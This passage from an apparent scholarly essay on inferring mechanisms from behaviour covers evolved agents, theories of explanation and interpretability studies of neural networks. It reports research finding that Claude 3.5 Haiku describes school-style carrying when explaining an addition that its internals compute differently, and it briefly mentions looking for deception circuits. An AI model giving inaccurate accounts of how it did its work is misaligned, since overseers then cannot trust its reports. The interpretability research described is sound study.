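E, S and M are the states of the environment, the sensors and the agent's other units, including its motor units. As in the formula for transfer entropy, H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that small and large blocks are equally common and all the sensors are off. The block's size is then uncertain by 1 bit. If one unit recorded the size earlier, no uncertainty remains and R = 1. If the unit is right 89 per cent of the time, R is about 0.5, and the agent misrepresents the block the other 11 per cent of the time. If the sensors reveal the size, R = 0 whatever the unit has recorded.

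Subtracting what the sensors provide excludes trivial cases such as a camera, whose internal state contains a lot of information about a scene, all of it copied from the current input.

The agents had four sensors with a gap in the middle, and had to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. The blocks fell diagonally, so an agent had to compare sensor readings from at least two moments to predict where a block would land. Marstaller and colleagues described the environment by four features: whether any sensor was on, which side of the agent the block was on, how large the block was and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that their choice of features reflects their own view of what matters.

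Marstaller and colleagues evolved 200 populations of Markov brains and 200 of artificial neural networks for 10,000 generations. Average R rose in both groups. Among the final Markov brains, those with higher R tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The neural networks showed no clear relationship (−0.10), although the best of them made the right choice in 77 of 80 trials. Success therefore does not always require a high R. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the neural networks store information less easily because their units can combine signals in fewer ways.

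A high R does not show that an agent uses the information, just as the spike totals in the Lego vehicle did not show that it steered by them. Marstaller and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the Markov brains do use it. As the brains evolved, their movements came to depend less on the latest sensor readings and more on their internal states. Some of R may also reflect the agent's effect on its surroundings, because M includes the motor units and the agent's own movements help determine which side the block is on.

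The two sides define "representation" differently. Beer's agent would very probably have an R above zero, because its network carries traces of earlier input, but Beer explicitly rejects defining representation as correlated internal states. Some of Marstaller and colleagues' findings also fit his view. Information about one feature was usually spread over several units, some units carried information about several features, and the features a unit represented changed during evolution.

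Marstaller and colleagues also describe Beer's network as entering an "attractor representing a category", after which the agent can act without memory. Beer's analysis doesn't support this description, because with either shape the network could be heading for a state in which the agent would stop. They named a state of the network after the category an observer expects to find.

An interchange intervention could test the stronger claim about the Markov brains. While the sensors are off, an experimenter could replace the internal state of an agent facing a small block with its state from a matching run with a large one. If the agent then avoided the small block, its internal state would stand in for the block's size in something close to Beer's sense. Marstaller and colleagues describe forcing one unit to stay on or off, but that method shows only whether the unit matters.

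### Mechanisms, functions and patterns

Philosophers disagree about how closely an explanation has to match a system's internal structure. Carl Craver, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), holds that explaining an ability means showing which parts produce it, what they do and how they are organised. By his test, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the ability and exercising the ability changes what the part does. So if an agent has a real width comparator, disturbing the comparator should affect avoidance, and presenting a wide object should affect the comparator.

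In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver apply this view to psychological models. They regard a diagram of boxes labelled by function as a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out structural details. The sketch can guide research, but it becomes a full explanation only when researchers fill in those details.

Robert Cummins had defended a less demanding view in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He argued that we can explain a complicated ability by breaking it into simpler abilities and showing how they combine. The simpler abilities need not belong to separate parts. For example, a person can multiply 27 by 32 by multiplying single digits, carrying and adding, and the whole person performs each step.

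On Cummins's view, an analysis explains more when it breaks an ability into others that are much less sophisticated and different in kind. "It avoids wide objects because it has a wide-object avoider" only re-describes the behaviour, so it explains nothing. A circuit that measures width and compares it with 33 does break the ability down, but it fails for Beer's agent because its predictions are wrong.

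Daniel Weiskopf, in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), argues that a psychological model can explain even if its elements do not map neatly onto parts of the brain. He considers reification a legitimate modelling technique because it can be useful to treat something spread out and changeable as a stable object. This is reasonable as long as nobody expects to be able to find that object and remove it.

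Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to take such descriptions seriously without claiming that they name internal parts. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows the data to be described more briefly than by listing them. Suppose an agent catches about half the objects in 1,000 trials. Listing the outcomes takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "catches narrow things" is wrong in 30 trials, identifying those trials takes about 190 bits, plus a few more to state the rule. The pattern is therefore real, and ignoring it means losing an efficient way to predict the agent. But Systems A and B would show the same pattern, even though only System A contains a comparator.

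A comparator would not count as an explanation under any of these positions if the only evidence for it were the behaviour it is meant to explain. The positions differ more over cases like Phattanasri and colleagues' learning circuit, where a six-state machine predicts ordinary trials and its states correspond to regions of the network's state space. Cummins and Weiskopf could accept this machine as an explanation as it stands. Craver and Piccinini would also want to know which neurons and connections produce those regions.

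### The same charge against dynamical accounts

Researchers who reject internal modules often explain behaviour by the dynamics of the whole system, but this can be a re-description too. David Kaplan and Craver make the charge in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). One of their main examples is a model by Haken, Kelso and Bunz of people moving both index fingers rhythmically:

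dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The variable φ is the phase difference between the fingers. It is 0 when the matching muscles of the two hands contract together and 180 degrees when they alternate. Alternation is stable only while b exceeds a/4. In the model, the ratio of b to a falls as the movements get faster, so above a certain speed the fingers should switch from alternating to moving together, as people's fingers do.

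Kaplan and Craver argue that the equation describes this switch without explaining it, because nothing in it corresponds to a part of the nervous system or to a causal connection between parts. Defenders can reply that the model made new predictions, that alternation would become more variable and take longer to recover from a disturbance just before the switch, and that experimenters found both effects. The model is therefore more than a re-description of the original observation, although it does not identify what produces the switch.

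Beer anticipated this charge against his own work. He concedes that one could call his account of the two bundles of trajectories "primarily descriptive", although it had made a successful prediction. He holds that explaining such a structure requires decomposing the coupled system and studying how its components interact.

To do this for circles, he estimated the map of the agent's steady velocities by adding up the separate effects of four interneurons. The result was close to the true map but not exact, because the neurons' effects do not simply add. This account has no circle detector, yet it meets much of Craver's standard, since it identifies parts, shows what they do and correctly predicts the effect of cutting a connection.

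Claims about social interaction need the same care. Saying that two agents find each other because "the interaction" recognises a partner only moves the supposed module from the individual to the pair. The drift in the body-matching task is a better explanation because it follows from the lengths of the two links and the way the agents search. An experimenter can change the drift by altering either link, and can predict its direction before the agents move.

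## Behavioural evidence about larger neural networks

Researchers also infer internal parts from behaviour in networks with thousands or billions of weights. These networks are usually trained rather than evolved. A program repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Like a fitness function, this process rewards correct results however the network produces them, so a network that adds numbers, predicts orbits or sorts images correctly may not do so as a person would.

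### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do addition that wraps around at 59. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to move information between items in a sequence, normally in amounts that depend on the items. One network had normal attention, while the other had fixed attention that treated both inputs equally. Both got every sum right.

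In both, training had arranged the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a has the position

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. An earlier analysis led by Neel Nanda had found networks that seemed to add the two angles, and Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. To add angles, a network has to multiply its inputs, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Normal attention can do this multiplication.

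The network with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour face, this point lies at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies near the edge at 195 degrees, in the opposite direction. The points for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the point is on. It can treat opposite directions alike by taking absolute values, which is easy for the units in these networks.

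Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the network chooses the answer with the highest one:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is small when the two numbers are almost opposite each other. On a 12-hour face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both put the average at the centre, so the network can't distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. The trained network avoided this problem by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

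An experimenter can distinguish the two networks by their scores but not by their final answers. In the network with fixed attention, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With one circle isolated, that formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. An experimenter who could see the scores could therefore have found evidence against the Clock without examining the network's internals. That evidence would have pointed to the Pizza only if someone had already thought of it. Networks can also use algorithms other than these two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the other algorithms largely unexplained.

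In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, only 10 in that range leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In the trained networks, each group of neurons responds at one frequency and is active for a set of possible answers that includes the correct one. Together, the groups narrow the possible answers down to one. These sets only roughly match sets of numbers with the same remainder, so McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm approximate. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number at which addition wraps around,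 and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had compared. In their model, the input to each first-layer neuron is approximately

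cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, the whole group's activity depends only on the average of the two positions, as in the Pizza. The values of φ₁ and φ₂ were usually close in networks with either kind of attention. Even in a "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues released, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in one group's activity, and a plot of the activity along those directions showed the Pizza's disc.

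This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network represent the inputs in much the same way, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm. The model of a neuron excludes the Clock, so the conclusion that they share an algorithm depends on how well real neurons fit the model. In the networks with normal attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few neurons that also responded directly to the sum. One of the older measures still separated the two groups of networks fairly well, though not perfectly. Even researchers who could read every weight have disagreed about whether these networks use one algorithm or two, partly because they describe the networks at different levels of detail.

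### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Unlike Beer's agent, a language model can give an explanation of how it did a task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared one such explanation with the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

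Most of the model's neurons take part in many unrelated tasks, which makes them hard to interpret. To find out what the model had done, Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate parts of the original with 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. For a particular prompt, the team then drew an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another and the answer. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested their graphs by changing the corresponding activity in the original.

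The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model later described carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process. The model's explanation is still behaviour, but it is evidence of how people describe addition rather than how this model adds.

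The model's mistakes might be better evidence of how it adds than its explanation. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more. A model with a poor estimate of the sum could be ten too high or too low, even when there is nothing to carry. If the model gets every two-digit sum right, the experimenter needs harder sums.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, used mistakes of this kind. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to choose each digit before it has written the ones that might produce a carry. They propose that language models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, the first digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens add to 9, so this depends on the units, which are too far ahead. With random digits, the next column leaves the carry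 uncertain in 10 per cent of cases when adding two numbers and 20 per cent when adding three. The models failed where looking one digit ahead was not enough, which would be hard to explain if the models carried digits in the usual way. Baeumel and colleagues also supported their proposal by probing the models' internal activity and intervening on a circuit.

The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku does well on some of the tests that separate a real module from a re-description. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in texts that never mention addition, including a list of academic references where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore does the same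 job in different contexts, and changing it alters the answer predictably.

The evidence that the model doesn't carry is less direct. The graphs leave out minor influences, and the replacement model doesn't capture everything in the original, so the original could have a carrying step that the graph doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show how attention selects the information it moves.

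### Intermediate steps and plans

Psychologists often explain a correct answer by an unseen intermediate step. Someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas presumably thinks of Texas first. A language model that answers "Austin" might do this too, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, and it shows that the model can use the state to find the capital. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path, so the behaviour had more than one cause.

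Lindsey and colleagues also looked for planning in poetry. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The rhyme alone doesn't show that the model planned ahead, since it could have written most of the line and then found a word that fitted. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

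These interventions are good evidence that the model represents possible final words in advance and that these representations affect how the line ends. They don't establish that the model has a planning module that does the same for other tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. "Planning" also suggests abilities that the experiments did not test, such as comparing several complete lines or abandoning a plan that has gone wrong. The term is reasonable for what the features do at the line break, but beyond that, the comparison with human planning is an analogy.

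### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions but did not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits, using the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and asked whether it had learned something like Newton's mechanics. The transformer predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen.

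They then used a test called an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. The idea is that a network that has learned the underlying state of a system should use that state when it learns a new task. In the simplest version, the system has a limited number of states, and several different inputs can lead to the same state. The experimenter gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, trains a copy of the network on a few labelled inputs and records its answers to others. After repeating this with many sets of labels, the experimenter calculates two scores:

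respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that gives every input the same answer gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second, so neither score is enough alone. A network that has learned the label of every state gets 1 on the first and about 0.5 on the second, because two random labels match half the time.

Orbits need a more general version of the test, because positions and velocities vary continuously. For each pair of inputs, Vafa and colleagues measured how well the network's answer to one predicted its answer to the other across many small datasets. The network's generalisations poorly matched those of an ideal learner that knew the true Newtonian state. They also trained the network further to output the force on a planet. Its forces were inaccurate, and a program that searched for a formula to describe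 them found a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data used. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb that do not generalise.

They also tested networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the full arrangement of the board, which is understandable because they had learned to predict legal next moves.

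The probe is a behavioural test because it uses only the network's answers after further training. One advantage is that decodable information counts only if the network uses it. But the probe measures what the network learns easily in further training, which may not be what it used to predict orbits. A network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, would have a correct and compact model of orbits but might still fail a test about forces. The changing laws of gravity are evidence that the network used rules of thumb in the force task, but they do not rule out that it used a good geometric method to predict orbits.

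Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the same network for the cause of its failure. Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, a separate symbol with no built-in relation to its neighbours. The network had to learn which tokens were close together in space, but did so only roughly. The best linear reading of a coordinate from the learned tokens had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represents distances poorly would have trouble calculating forces.

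Liu and colleagues then trained transformers directly on the coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, to stop small errors from building up. They report that the amount of past data available to the network determined what it learned. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian force. A short history can be enough because, over a small time step Δ, Newton's law gives approximately

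r(t + Δ) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and GM sets the strength of gravity. Suppose that GM = 1, Δ = 0.2, and the planet moves anticlockwise in a circle of radius 1. If it is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987), the formula puts it next at (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

Two networks can therefore predict the same orbit accurately, one from its overall shape and the other from local forces. The results count against a general claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, but they do not overturn Vafa and colleagues' finding about their own network. Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset, with one planet moving around a fixed sun. They also chose the short history because they knew Newton's law needs only recent positions. Someone studying an unknown system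 would not know which restriction to impose.

### Whether looking inside gives one answer

The dispute over modular addition could be specific to that task, or it could reflect a general problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a unique explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

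Researchers can explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit that reproduces it and then interpreting that circuit, or by starting with an algorithm and looking for the parts of the network that match it. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network under interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

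One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit's activity is high only when both of its input units are high. The unit computes AND if high activity stands for "true", but OR if low activity does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Researchers who know what the network's final outputs mean can rule out some interpretations, but they may have no independent way to decide what an intermediate unit's activity stands for.

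The results of Méloux and colleagues are stronger in one respect than the earlier proof about unrestricted mappings in causal abstraction, because they come from listing the candidates in actual networks. But those networks were tiny, and larger ones might have more or fewer candidates. Some ambiguities also matter less than others. The AND and OR readings predict the same activity after any intervention, so a researcher who wants to predict that activity can use either. But if two circuits respond differently to damage, they are different hypotheses, and a further experiment can distinguish them.

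Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the field lacks agreed rules for moving from a result to a claim about a mechanism. They propose that researchers treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. Researchers would then show that the network uses the information they have found, work out what each part does and how the parts depend on one another, and check which findings hold in other networks or conditions. At every stage, they would ask how much the result depends on the measurement method.

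Interventions can mislead researchers about what a part contributes. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches where sudden silencing disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover after permanent damage. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Removing parts of a language model can cause the opposite error. When researchers remove some of a model's attention heads, later parts of the model can partly compensate, so the effect of the removal understates what the heads normally do.

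Disturbing parts in combination can reveal how they depend on one another, as with lesions in evolved agents. In mice preparing to move, silencing one side of a motor area disturbs its activity only briefly. Silencing both sides keeps the normal pattern from returning before the time to move. This suggests that each side can maintain the preparatory activity and restore it in the other.

Hu and colleagues are right that researchers often confuse these claims, and the same mistakes appear in work on small agents. But their principles don't specify how much evidence is enough at each step, or what to do when two explanations pass equally well. They suggest looking for what stays the same across networks. For example, separately trained tools may find different individual features in one model but the same broader set of directions containing them. The broader description is then more reliable,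 although it may not be detailed enough to identify a particular part.

### What behavioural tests contribute

Internal analysis can leave several explanations possible, so researchers still need careful studies of behaviour. The first reason is that they need to know what they are explaining. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue this using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system does, what algorithm it uses, and which physical parts carry out the algorithm. For example, a cash register adds, but it could do so with decimal or binary numbers, and with gears or electronic circuits.

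He and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has concentrated on the parts and neglected what the system does. They say, for example, that before looking for a circuit that makes a language model deceive people, researchers need to define what counts as lying for such a model and find out when it lies. Otherwise they may find a circuit for something else, such as making mistakes or playing a character, and mistake it for a deception circuit.

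Behavioural tests can also refute a proposed mechanism. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) showed this with a task of deciding whether an image of lines contained a closed outline. Psychologists believe that people do this by contour integration, which combines information from distant parts of the image. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, reached 99.95 per cent accuracy after training, compared with 88.39 per cent for people. This result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network integrated contours too.

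Funke and colleagues tested the network on fifteen new versions of the images. It handled curved outlines and outlines with more sides, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in thickness or colour. These changes should have little effect on a system that has learned what a closed outline is. However, the results don't rule out that the network had learned this and failed for another reason, such as not detecting the new lines properly.

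They then showed that the task did not require contour integration. A second network, BagNet-33, could combine evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels but could not relate distant parts of an outline to one another, and it still reached nearly 90 per cent. Its best clue was the end of a short line, which appeared only in open outlines because the distracting lines in the training images were all longer. ResNet-50 might have relied on the same clue, but another behavioural test counted against this. When the distracting lines included short ones, BagNet-33 failed while ResNet-50 still did well. The tests weakened the case for both mechanisms but did not identify the one ResNet-50 used.

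In the same paper, Funke and colleagues challenged the idea that networks need feedback to judge whether two shapes are the same. Earlier networks without feedback had done badly at this, while a version with an attention-like mechanism had succeeded. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50, which has no feedback, that had been trained to recognise ordinary images, and trained it further on 28,000 examples per problem. It did well on all the problems. This one success is enough to show that feedback is not necessary for the task, but it leaves open whether people use feedback to do it.

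There is also a practical reason to study behaviour: companies offer many language models only as a service, so outside researchers can send them text and read the replies but cannot inspect or change the weights. They can still establish where a model fails, whether irrelevant details change its answers, and whether a proposed algorithm predicts its mistakes. They can also run inductive bias probes if the company allows further training, or if they put the new examples in the prompt.

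Even researchers with full access to a model's internals depend on behaviour to check their work. Lindsey and colleagues consider an intervention's effect on the model's output their most important validation. Some of the effects they measure on other features follow automatically from how they intervene, so those effects are weak evidence that the graph is right. The output is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on how they named the features.

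### From small agents to large networks

Some lessons from small agents apply directly to large networks. Networks could score well on the contour task by relying on the short lines, just as agents could on the circle-and-diamond task by relying on width. The remedy in both cases was to create stimuli in which the two cues disagreed. The compensation that Hu and colleagues describe in language models is a larger version of the problem with redundant logic gates in Markov brains.

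It is harder to design such stimuli for a language model. Beer knew that his agent had never met a hybrid shape, but nobody can check a language model's training data so easily, and a problem that looks new may resemble one the model has already seen. The training data also contains people's descriptions of their own thinking. Unlike a small agent, a language model can imitate these descriptions, as its explanation of carrying showed.

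Scale also limits what researchers can claim after examining a network's internals. Beer could check his explanation against the full equations of his agent, but a graph of a language model's features covers only one prompt and omits much of the model's computation for that prompt. Researchers can be confident that a particular path matters there and still know little about how often the model uses it.

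In other respects, large networks may be easier to explain. Beer's agent has to use the same five interneurons for everything, so its lack of a width detector is weak evidence that a large network would lack one. A larger network has room for more specialised parts, and training may favour parts that are useful in many tasks. The feature for adding 6 and 9 seems to be an example. But such features are patterns spread across many neurons, and the method used to find them affects which ones appear. Researchers who find one reusable part still have to test whether the rest of the network divides up as neatly.

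Interventions are also simpler to interpret while a transformer calculates a single word, because its input stays fixed, unlike a moving agent's, and an experimenter can follow the effect of a change from one layer to the next. This advantage disappears over longer text, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input.
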